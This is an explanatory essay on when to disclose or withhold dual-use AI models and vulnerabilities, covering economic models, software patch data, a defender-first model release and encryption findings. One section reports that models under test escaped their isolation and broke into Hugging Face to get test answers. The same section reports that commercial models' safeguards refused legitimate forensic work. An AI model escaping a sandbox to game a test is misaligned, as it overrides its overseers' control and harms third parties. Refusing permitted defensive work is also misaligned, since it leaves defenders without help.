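Another problem for defenders is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker would find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tested for a million hours would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that particular bug first. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, used this kind of reasoning to argue that if flaws are numerous and unrelated, disclosure could do more harm than good, because fixing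 one flaw hardly makes a program safer, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy easy to attack.

Anderson's theorem is a good reason to doubt any claim that open or closed software is safer in general. It is less relevant to pathogens or AI models that people could use as weapons. The theorem concerns attackers who look for flaws in a system in order to break it, whereas someone with a recipe for a virus doesn't need to find a flaw to use it.

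### Swire's four cases

Peter Swire, an American law professor, wanted to reconcile two slogans: "there is no security through obscurity", from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", an American military warning from the Second World War. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, announced a model that would explain when each is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

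| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire illustrates the military case with a base protected by booby traps. Publishing the traps' locations would help an enemy, and outsiders could teach the base's commanders little about where to put them. The commanders can also tell their own soldiers privately and order them to act. A maker of popular software usually can't do either, because it doesn't know who all its users are, can't reach them without also reaching attackers, and can't make them install a fix.

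The two also differ in how often an enemy can attack. A hidden trap works best the first time, and an attacker who falls into it may not get a second chance. But a hacker can probe a firewall or a copy of a program repeatedly with almost no effort or risk, learning something each time. Swire thought secrecy would be much less effective in such cases. The same reasoning suggests that a company can't rely for long on hiding how a chatbot's filters work, since anyone can send the chatbot thousands of questions. Keeping the weights secret is more useful, because an attacker can learn how a model behaves by questioning it but can't obtain the model itself that way, although distillation can copy some of its abilities.

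Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the paper great but only "semi-mathematical", because Swire ranked the effects as high or low and gave no numbers. This is a serious weakness when disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders, because the model then gives no answer unless someone can tell which effect is larger. Publishing the mousepox paper was probably such a case, and so is releasing an AI model that can both find software flaws and help fix them.

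Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied a similar choice for governments, such as whether to publish the weaknesses of nuclear power plants when terrorists might read about them. They found that the better choice depends on how likely the terrorists are to know already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Later models of AI release use much the same two factors.

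### How long to wait before publishing a flaw

Swire's model helps someone decide whether to disclose, but coordinated disclosure also requires deciding when. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) worked out the best delay before disclosing a software flaw. In their model, a social planner (in practice a body such as CERT/CC) keeps the flaw secret for a protected period, and the software's maker decides when to release a patch.

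The best delay before disclosing a flaw balances the risk that attackers will find it themselves against the risk of exposing users who have no patch. It also depends on how the maker will respond to a deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu found that makers usually patch later than is best for society, because their customers suffer much of the damage. A planner should therefore set a shorter delay than it would if makers bore all the costs.

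For example, suppose a company bears a tenth of the damage from attacks on its product, and could patch a flaw a month sooner for an extra $100,000 (these numbers are invented). While the flaw is secret, the faster patch would prevent $500,000 of damage. The company would save only $50,000 of that, so it wouldn't pay for the faster patch. If the flaw were about to become public, attacks would become more common and the faster patch might prevent $2 million of damage. The company's share would then be $200,000, so it would pay. Making the company liable for more of the damage would have the same effect without the extra attacks.

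Anderson's experience suggests that a generous deadline can achieve nothing. One manufacturer had nine months' notice of a flaw and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. But a deadline only works if more effort can produce a fix faster. Giving a vaccine maker less notice of a new pathogen would not remove the need for clinical trials.

### Why AI may differ from software

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it described the policy as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. One critic, who had helped replicate the model at Brown University, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that neither OpenAI nor its critics could assume that AI research resembles a software flaw. It listed the factors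 that determine whether publishing a piece of research promotes misuse or helps prevent it.

For attackers, they considered two main factors:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another;
- whether they could understand and apply it, which depends on their skills and on how much of the necessary knowledge the publication contains.

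Both factors also apply to defenders, and three more affect what defenders can do with the knowledge:

- how many extra people will work on a solution once they know about the problem;
- whether an effective solution exists;
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps strong research groups that were close to reaching it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves after reading the paper. Trained weights help anyone who can run the model but could not afford to train it. A developer deciding whether to release each component is therefore also deciding which attackers and defenders to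 help.

The last two factors favor disclosing software flaws. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in every building by hand. Nuclear weapons are harder still to counter, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better defenses, such as bunkers.

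Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can imitate people. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor telephone calls to use it, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

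That conclusion applies more to some uses of AI than to others. Current models can find unknown flaws in software, and the software's maker can patch those flaws in the usual way, so the lessons of computer security are more relevant to that use than they were to GPT-2. They are still a poor guide to impersonation or biological weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe also considered only effects on misuse, so a publication that slightly reduced security might still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

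Researchers often defend a publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe made the controversial choice to tell researchers to ignore this and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is good advice for people writing a rule for everyone, because if every group excuses itself by pointing to the others, they will all publish. But a developer that has no influence over its rivals still needs to know whether withholding its own work would delay anyone.

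### Commey's model of delay

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) tries to answer that question quantitatively by comparing how different release policies affect three groups once a laboratory has built a dual-use AI model. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. *Distributed defenders* are the many independent organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection, often with few resources. *Opportunistic attackers* would misuse the model mainly because a public release made it easy to get.

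The model starts with how quickly each group can get a substitute. The rate λ is the chance per year that a group without a substitute will get one, and it is assumed to be constant. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's main example, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For instance, rates of 0.20 for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.50 for a rival's release add up to 0.95.

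The next step is to work out what a release adds. If the laboratory withholds the model, a group has a substitute at time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If it releases the model, and the group can use it immediately, the probability is 1. The release therefore raises the probability by e^(−λt). Multiplying by *q*, the usefulness of the model to that group, gives the capability that the release adds:

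capability added = q·e^(−λt)

With the example rates and equal usefulness (q = 1), a release adds 0.39 to the adversaries after one year and 0.50 to the defenders. Withholding the model would have hurt the defenders more, because they are slower to find substitutes. After three years the additions fall to about 0.06 and 0.12, since most members of both groups would have found a substitute by then. But opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of finding one, in which case their λ is close to zero and the release adds nearly the full *q* even after three years.

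Release can also favour the sophisticated adversaries. Suppose they are slow to find a substitute (λ_S = 0.2) and defenders are quick (λ_D = 1.5). After one year, the release adds e^(−1.5), or 0.223, for the defenders and e^(−0.2), or 0.819, for the adversaries, about 3.7 times as much. This might happen if the defenders were large technology companies with their own research laboratories, as Shevlane and Dafoe thought they would be in some cases.

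If a model is much more useful for attack than for defense, adversaries can gain more from its release even when they are the faster group. With λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5, and a model five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, the release adds 0.677 for adversaries and 0.607 for defenders. Deciding whether to release a model therefore requires judging how much harm or protection each group would produce with it, as well as knowing who has substitutes.

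### When release beats control

Commey then compares broad release with controlled access in a simple version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability. Under controlled access, adversaries will have a substitute during part of the future, and control prevents their harm only during the rest. He discounts later years at a rate ρ, which is 0.35 in his main example, so harm a year away counts for about 70 per cent as much as harm today. The discounted share of the future in which adversaries have a substitute is then λ_S/(λ_S + ρ).

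Suppose sophisticated adversaries with the model would do 10 units of harm a year. Suppose too that the release has other effects worth 4 units a year, after subtracting opportunistic misuse and any irreversible loss from the gains to defenders and the public. (These two numbers are invented.) Control is better if it prevents more than 4 of the 10 units, which means that adversaries must lack a substitute for more than 40 per cent of the discounted future. At the break-even point:

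λ_S/(λ_S + 0.35) = 0.6, so λ_S = 0.35 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.525

This threshold corresponds to an average wait of about 1.9 years. Release is better than control only if adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that. The general formula for the threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the share of the adversaries' harm that the other effects of release do not offset. In this case, θ is 0.6.

There may be no threshold. Control would be better regardless of the adversaries' speed if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses outweighed the other benefits, and release would be better regardless of their speed if the other benefits exceeded 10 units. Anything that makes a large community of defenders more productive usually lowers the threshold.

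In the extreme case, a state already has an equivalent model, so withholding the laboratory's model does not reduce that state's capability and may leave defenders worse off. Only the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses that control prevents can then justify it. This supports Amodei's view that closed weights offer no protection against a government that trains its own model in secret.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

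Under a defender-first release, selected defenders get the model before everyone else. They gain a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, and let τ be the number of years between the defenders' access and the public release.

Deployment and adversary acquisition are in a race. If the window never closed, the defenders would win with probability μ/(μ + λ_S), their share of the combined rate. The chance that at least one of the two events happens before the window closes is 1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ). Which comes first doesn't depend on when the first one happens, so the two can be multiplied:

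chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey works through a one-year window with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4). The defenders' share of the combined rate is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1 per cent. Multiplying this by the second factor, 1 − e^(−4.5), or 98.9 per cent, gives a chance of a head start of about 11 per cent. A longer window would hardly help, because even an endless one would raise the chance only to 11.1 per cent. If the defenders worked eight times as fast, at μ = 4, the chance would rise to about 50 per cent.

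With the rates in his main example (μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95), a one-year window gives about a 70 per cent chance. Announcing a year of early access therefore does not show that defenders will benefit. They may need money and staff to deploy fixes more than they need extra months.

The formula covers a single typical deployment. Commey leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would make a real window less effective. But the formula also leaves out the benefit of protection that arrives after the adversaries have the capability, which can still prevent some attacks.

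### What the simulations found

Commey also scored four policies on their overall effect on society. This version of the model treats a large gap between adversaries and defenders as disproportionately more harmful than a small one. He varied 13 inputs together across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy scored highest in each, then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges. The last column of the table shows the results for the wider ranges, where the figure for the defender-first window is the total minus the figures for the other three policies.

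| Policy | Score in the main example | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The shares in the table count cases within ranges that Commey chose, so the 43.6 per cent for safeguarded open weights is not the probability that they are best. The shares also change a lot with the ranges. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with the narrow ranges and in 32.3 per cent with the wide ones. All the inputs are illustrative, and he estimated none of them from data. He also warns against treating the best window in the main example, 1.72 years, as a recommendation, since it was close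 to the two-year maximum he allowed.

The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. When Commey divided the range of adversary speeds into quarters, controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference, with controlled access best in 2.5 per cent of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38.2 per cent where it was highest. The size of the benefits from wider access also mattered more than the adversaries' speed. So whether China or a criminal gang would soon have the same model may matter less than what everyone else would do with it.

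Safeguards do well in Commey's model because they deter opportunistic misuse, even though he assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. In the main example, he assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective. If they deterred less misuse or hindered defenders more often, a release with few restrictions could be better.

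Several of his assumptions affect the results. He treats the adversaries' and defenders' waiting times as independent, but a rival's public release would reach both groups on the same day. His main ranking also assumes that both groups can use published weights at once, although Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. When he added delays to the main example, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than adversaries did. The analysis also begins after the laboratory has built its model, so it leaves out how openness affects the race to build the next one.

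The treatment of catastrophe is a larger limitation for transformative technologies. At a discount rate of 0.35, harm 20 years away counts for less than a thousandth of the same harm today. Permanent losses can still affect the ranking through a separate one-time cost for irreversibility, but the analyst has to choose its size. Someone who thinks a release carries even a small risk of extinction could enter a cost large enough to make control the best policy almost everywhere, and the model provides no way to check whether that person is right.

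### What someone would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to use the model for a real decision:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders need to get one they can legally use, and at what cost;
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection;
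- how many attackers would act only because of an easy public release, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection a larger community of defenders produces, and how the cost of turning capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into attacks;
- how often the controls on hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

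The last of these became a practical problem when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion into its systems. This one case doesn't show how common such refusals are.

Researchers measure how many months open models trail closed ones, but this lag is not a substitute for the first two quantities. An adversary might steal a model long before anyone publishes an equivalent, and a small hospital might still be unable to run an open model years after its release. Whether a model is adequate also depends on the task, since one that finds software flaws may be unable to carry out an attack or write a reliable patch.

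The time defenders take to deploy protection should be the easiest to measure. A developer that gives selected defenders early access could ask each of them to report when it had a tested fix and how many systems had received it. The adversaries' waiting time is much harder to measure, because a government or criminal group that has stolen a model has strong reason to hide the theft.

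## Software security: do fixes outrun attacks?

Researchers have measured repair times in computer security for more than twenty years. They have records of when flaws became public, when software makers released patches, when attacks began and when users installed the patches. In most other fields, people debating openness have to guess at these dates.

### What publicity does to patches and attacks

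Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Once a flaw was public, a software maker that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. At a constant daily rate, that would cut an average wait of 50 days to about 20. Makers of open-source software also released patches faster than makers of closed software. The data come from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common, so the exact figure may no longer hold. But faster patching after disclosure fits the theory that makers delay when their customers bear most of the damage.

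Attackers respond to publicity too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) logged attacks on decoy computers and found that secret flaws attracted fewer attacks on average than flaws that were public and patched. When a maker patched an unannounced flaw, attacks jumped, probably because the patch showed attackers where to look, and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

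*Before We Knew It*, by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012), reports the largest effect. They searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on software flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which had been attacked in secret for ten months on average. Disclosure brought in far more attackers, and the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Attack counts don't show whether the attacks before or after disclosure did more damage, because attackers with a secret flaw tend to save it for a few valuable targets.

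Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra (2011) found much smaller differences when they compared disclosure policies using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to slightly more clients, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Eric Rescorla (2003) tracked web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts internet traffic. Two weeks later, more than two-thirds of the vulnerable servers he was watching still had the flaw. Many administrators acted only when a worm began to exploit it.

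Open-source projects also usually write their fixes in public, which can alert attackers to a flaw. Frank Li and Vern Paxson (2017) studied more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that an attacker who watched the code could often learn of a flaw weeks or months before the official announcement. About 7 per cent of the fixes were incomplete. A third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years.

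*Milk or Wine*, by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), provides some evidence against Rescorla's argument that flaws may be too numerous for fixes to help much. They tracked OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security, over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent over time, as they would if the supply of flaws were running out. Progress was slow, since the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

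### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let strangers read private data from a server's memory. It entered the released code in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty code in that time, but few people had reason to. OpenSSL protected a large part of the world's online commerce, yet it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Raymond's law depends on having enough reviewers, and making code public does not guarantee them.

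Two teams then found the flaw independently at about the same time. A Google engineer found it by auditing the source code, while the Finnish company Codenomicon found it without the source, as it was improving a tool that tests software from outside.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular secure websites had been vulnerable. They found no sign of attacks before the announcement in the recorded traffic they checked, but attacks began within a day of it. Two days after the announcement, 11 per cent of popular secure websites were still vulnerable, and after two months 3 per cent were. In an experiment, the researchers warned one group of server operators before another. Over the following days, about 40 per cent of the first group patched, compared with 27 per cent of the group not yet warned, so direct messages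 reached some operators whom the public announcement had missed.

The Log4Shell flaw was fixed quickly in 2021, but users were slow to install the fix. The flaw had been in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing, since 2013. A security engineer at Alibaba reported it privately on 24 November. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix just over two weeks later, and three more versions before the end of the year because the first was incomplete. Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, found traces of attacks from 1 December, nine days before the flaw became public, but no mass exploitation until afterwards.

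Many organisations did not know they had Log4j, because it was built into other products. One US government department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. When the security company Veracode checked about 38,000 applications in late 2023, 2.8 per cent still contained a version vulnerable to the original attack.

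A contributor using the name Jia Tan sabotaged XZ Utils, a small compression tool that most Linux systems include. One unpaid volunteer had maintained the tool for years. Jia Tan sent in useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could have given whoever controlled it access to a vast number of servers.

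Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to his test computer took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then it had reached test editions of several Linux systems but not the stable editions that most servers run. Freund could follow the problem into somebody else's program because he could examine its code. But part of the sabotage was only in the packaged release, not in the public code that reviewers normally read, so publishing the code had not exposed it.

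Open contribution gave the saboteur a way in, but closed companies have been infiltrated too. In 2020 spies put malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, which sells closed network software. About 18,000 customers downloaded the updates, and the attack was discovered roughly nine months later, when a security company investigated a breach of its own network. The comparison favours open code, but it covers only two cases, and Freund's discovery depended heavily on luck. It also leaves out backdoors that no one has found, and nobody knows how many there are.

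### Finding flaws with Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, AI had made the first step, finding flaws, much easier. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme is the clearest example so far of a defender-first release.

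Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It didn't need permission because the code was public, but it depended on each project's maintainers to fix the flaws it found. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. Several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down.

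A public dashboard tracks flaws of every severity from all of Anthropic's models. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

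Between May and November the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. In May Anthropic could say that most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November that period had passed for every flaw reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, more than 60 per cent of them would still have been unpatched.

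These are the company's own counts. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, although outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm that the details match once they are public.

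The figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast defenders turn early access into protection, which Commey needed but did not have. Between May and November maintainers patched 532 flaws, while an average of about 3,000 were waiting. That is roughly 0.4 patches a year for each waiting flaw, compared with 2.5 in his main example. With his rate for sophisticated adversaries, a one-year window would give a typical flaw about a 22 per cent chance, rather than 70 per cent, of being patched before those adversaries had an equivalent model. Maintainers probably fix the dangerous flaws first, so 0.4 is probably too low for those. But it also overstates the speed of protection, because patches still have to reach users.

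### Repair as the bottleneck

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that this is the main economic effect of AI on software security. Suspicions of flaws have become cheap, and the scarce resource is now people who can confirm them, write safe patches and ship them. They express the cost of an accepted fix as:

cost per fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

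G is the cost of generating N reports of possible flaws, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing tests and patches, and T the cost of the maintainers' own review and release work. The share of reports that are genuine is s.

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 reports for $20,000. Checking them takes two hours each at $100 an hour, or $200,000. If 400 are genuine and each fix takes 14 hours to prepare and review, that adds $560,000. The total is $780,000, or $1,950 per fix. If the model became free to run, the cost per fix would fall only to $1,900. But if a worse model produced 1,000 reports of which only 100 were genuine, each fix would cost $3,600, nearly all of it for human labor.

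Mozilla coped because it had paid engineers and an automated system that removed duplicates, tested patches and added them to the next release. Anthropic reports a similar contrast between its business customers and open-source projects. The customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. So the slow repairs in the table reflect who pays for maintenance more than whether the code is public.

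This weakens one common argument for releasing such models widely. If maintainers already have more genuine reports than they can handle, thousands of new users looking for flaws would mostly add to the backlog, and some of them would be attackers. Wider access would help if the new users also prepared good patches, or if it let small organisations check the code they run themselves. Pesoli and colleagues do think open-weight models matter for defence, because a few companies should not control what defenders pay for their tools, whether they can use them and whether they can inspect them.

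More flaws do not automatically mean more break-ins, because attackers often get in by other means. In Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20 per cent of cases, through stolen credentials in 22 per cent and through phishing in 16 per cent. A criminal who can trick an employee into giving up a password has little need for a newly discovered flaw. The security company Mandiant found a higher share for exploited flaws, 33 per cent, in its own investigations, so the proportion depends on whose cases are counted.

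Anthropic expected other companies to build models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, which would end the defenders' advantage. An industry letter in August made the same point more hopefully, urging companies to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Judging by the November figures, funding maintainers would probably help those repairs more than another few months of exclusive access.

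### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several sets of credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, or whether it was open or closed.

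Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking problems, with their usual refusals reduced so that it could measure their full ability. The test was supposed to run in isolation, but the models found and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

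Hugging Face's own AI tools had helped detect the attack. Its staff first tried leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Those models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company in the process.

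Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open models, concluded more broadly that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. The company's written account was more restrained and described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

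This incident proved that three things are possible. A closed model can do serious harm without leaking, because its own developer can lose control of it. Safeguards designed to stop attackers can also block defenders in an emergency. An open model some way behind the best can be good enough for forensic work.

The Hugging Face case can't show how often such incidents happen, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The company is also an unusual victim because it has expert staff and the hardware to run a large model. A hospital without either would have gained little from downloading the same model.

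Before the attack, OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and turned off its usual monitoring filters, leaving them in roughly the same condition as an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is a warning both about careless testing inside closed companies and about what a model this strong could do if anyone could download it.

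Better structured access might have solved part of the defenders' problem. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, and Anthropic runs a similar one. An organisation that joined such a programme before an attack would avoid the refusals, but it would still have to send its logs, including any passwords in them, to another company.

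### Weaknesses in encryption

A patch to one program would not fix the flaws announced in December 2026, because they were in mathematics that a large part of the internet uses. On 2 December US security agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the move in a joint statement (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

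Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

Anthropic had been more open when nobody's security depended on the result. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its December policy therefore looks like ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that the replacement already exists, so defenders can act on the warning without knowing what the weaknesses are. That was not true of the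 withheld toxin sequence. However, outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate danger.

The sharper dispute is over whether the companies should look for such weaknesses at all. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause that research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA then pushed back on the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The agency's exact request is therefore still uncertain.

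Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that codes earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her in support of continuing the research.

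Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, which is some evidence for her view, although their statement does not make clear whether they found the same ones. The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A company that stops looking for weaknesses has nothing new to steal, but it also gives no warning if somebody else is close to finding them. A small, well-guarded team would still provide most of that warning with less risk of theft, so the reported request for one is easier to defend than a complete halt.

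Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer. Even a prompt switch protects only new messages, because anyone who has recorded the old encrypted traffic can keep it until they can decrypt it.

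## Biology: publishing findings when defences take years

A software maker can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, and each copy costs almost nothing. Vaccines take much longer. Developers have to find a candidate, test it in animals and then in several stages of human trials, and make enough doses. Health workers then inject people one at a time. Before COVID-19, the fastest-developed vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. After four decades of research, there is still no vaccine for HIV.

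Commey's formula for a defender's head start gives a rough idea of how much slow defences matter. If defenders needed two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries were no faster than in his main example, the chance that a one-year head start works would fall from 70 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even 26 per cent is too optimistic for vaccines, because the formula assumes that a few defenders finish within weeks.

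Biologists have still published several findings that looked dangerous, usually because they thought other scientists needed them to prepare for an outbreak.

### The 1918 flu genome

In October 2005, American scientists reported that they had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the US government put the virus's full genome in a public database. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that people could misuse, had reviewed the work and supported publication. A new bird flu was spreading in Asia, and supporters hoped that understanding why the 1918 virus was so deadly would help them recognise the next dangerous strain.

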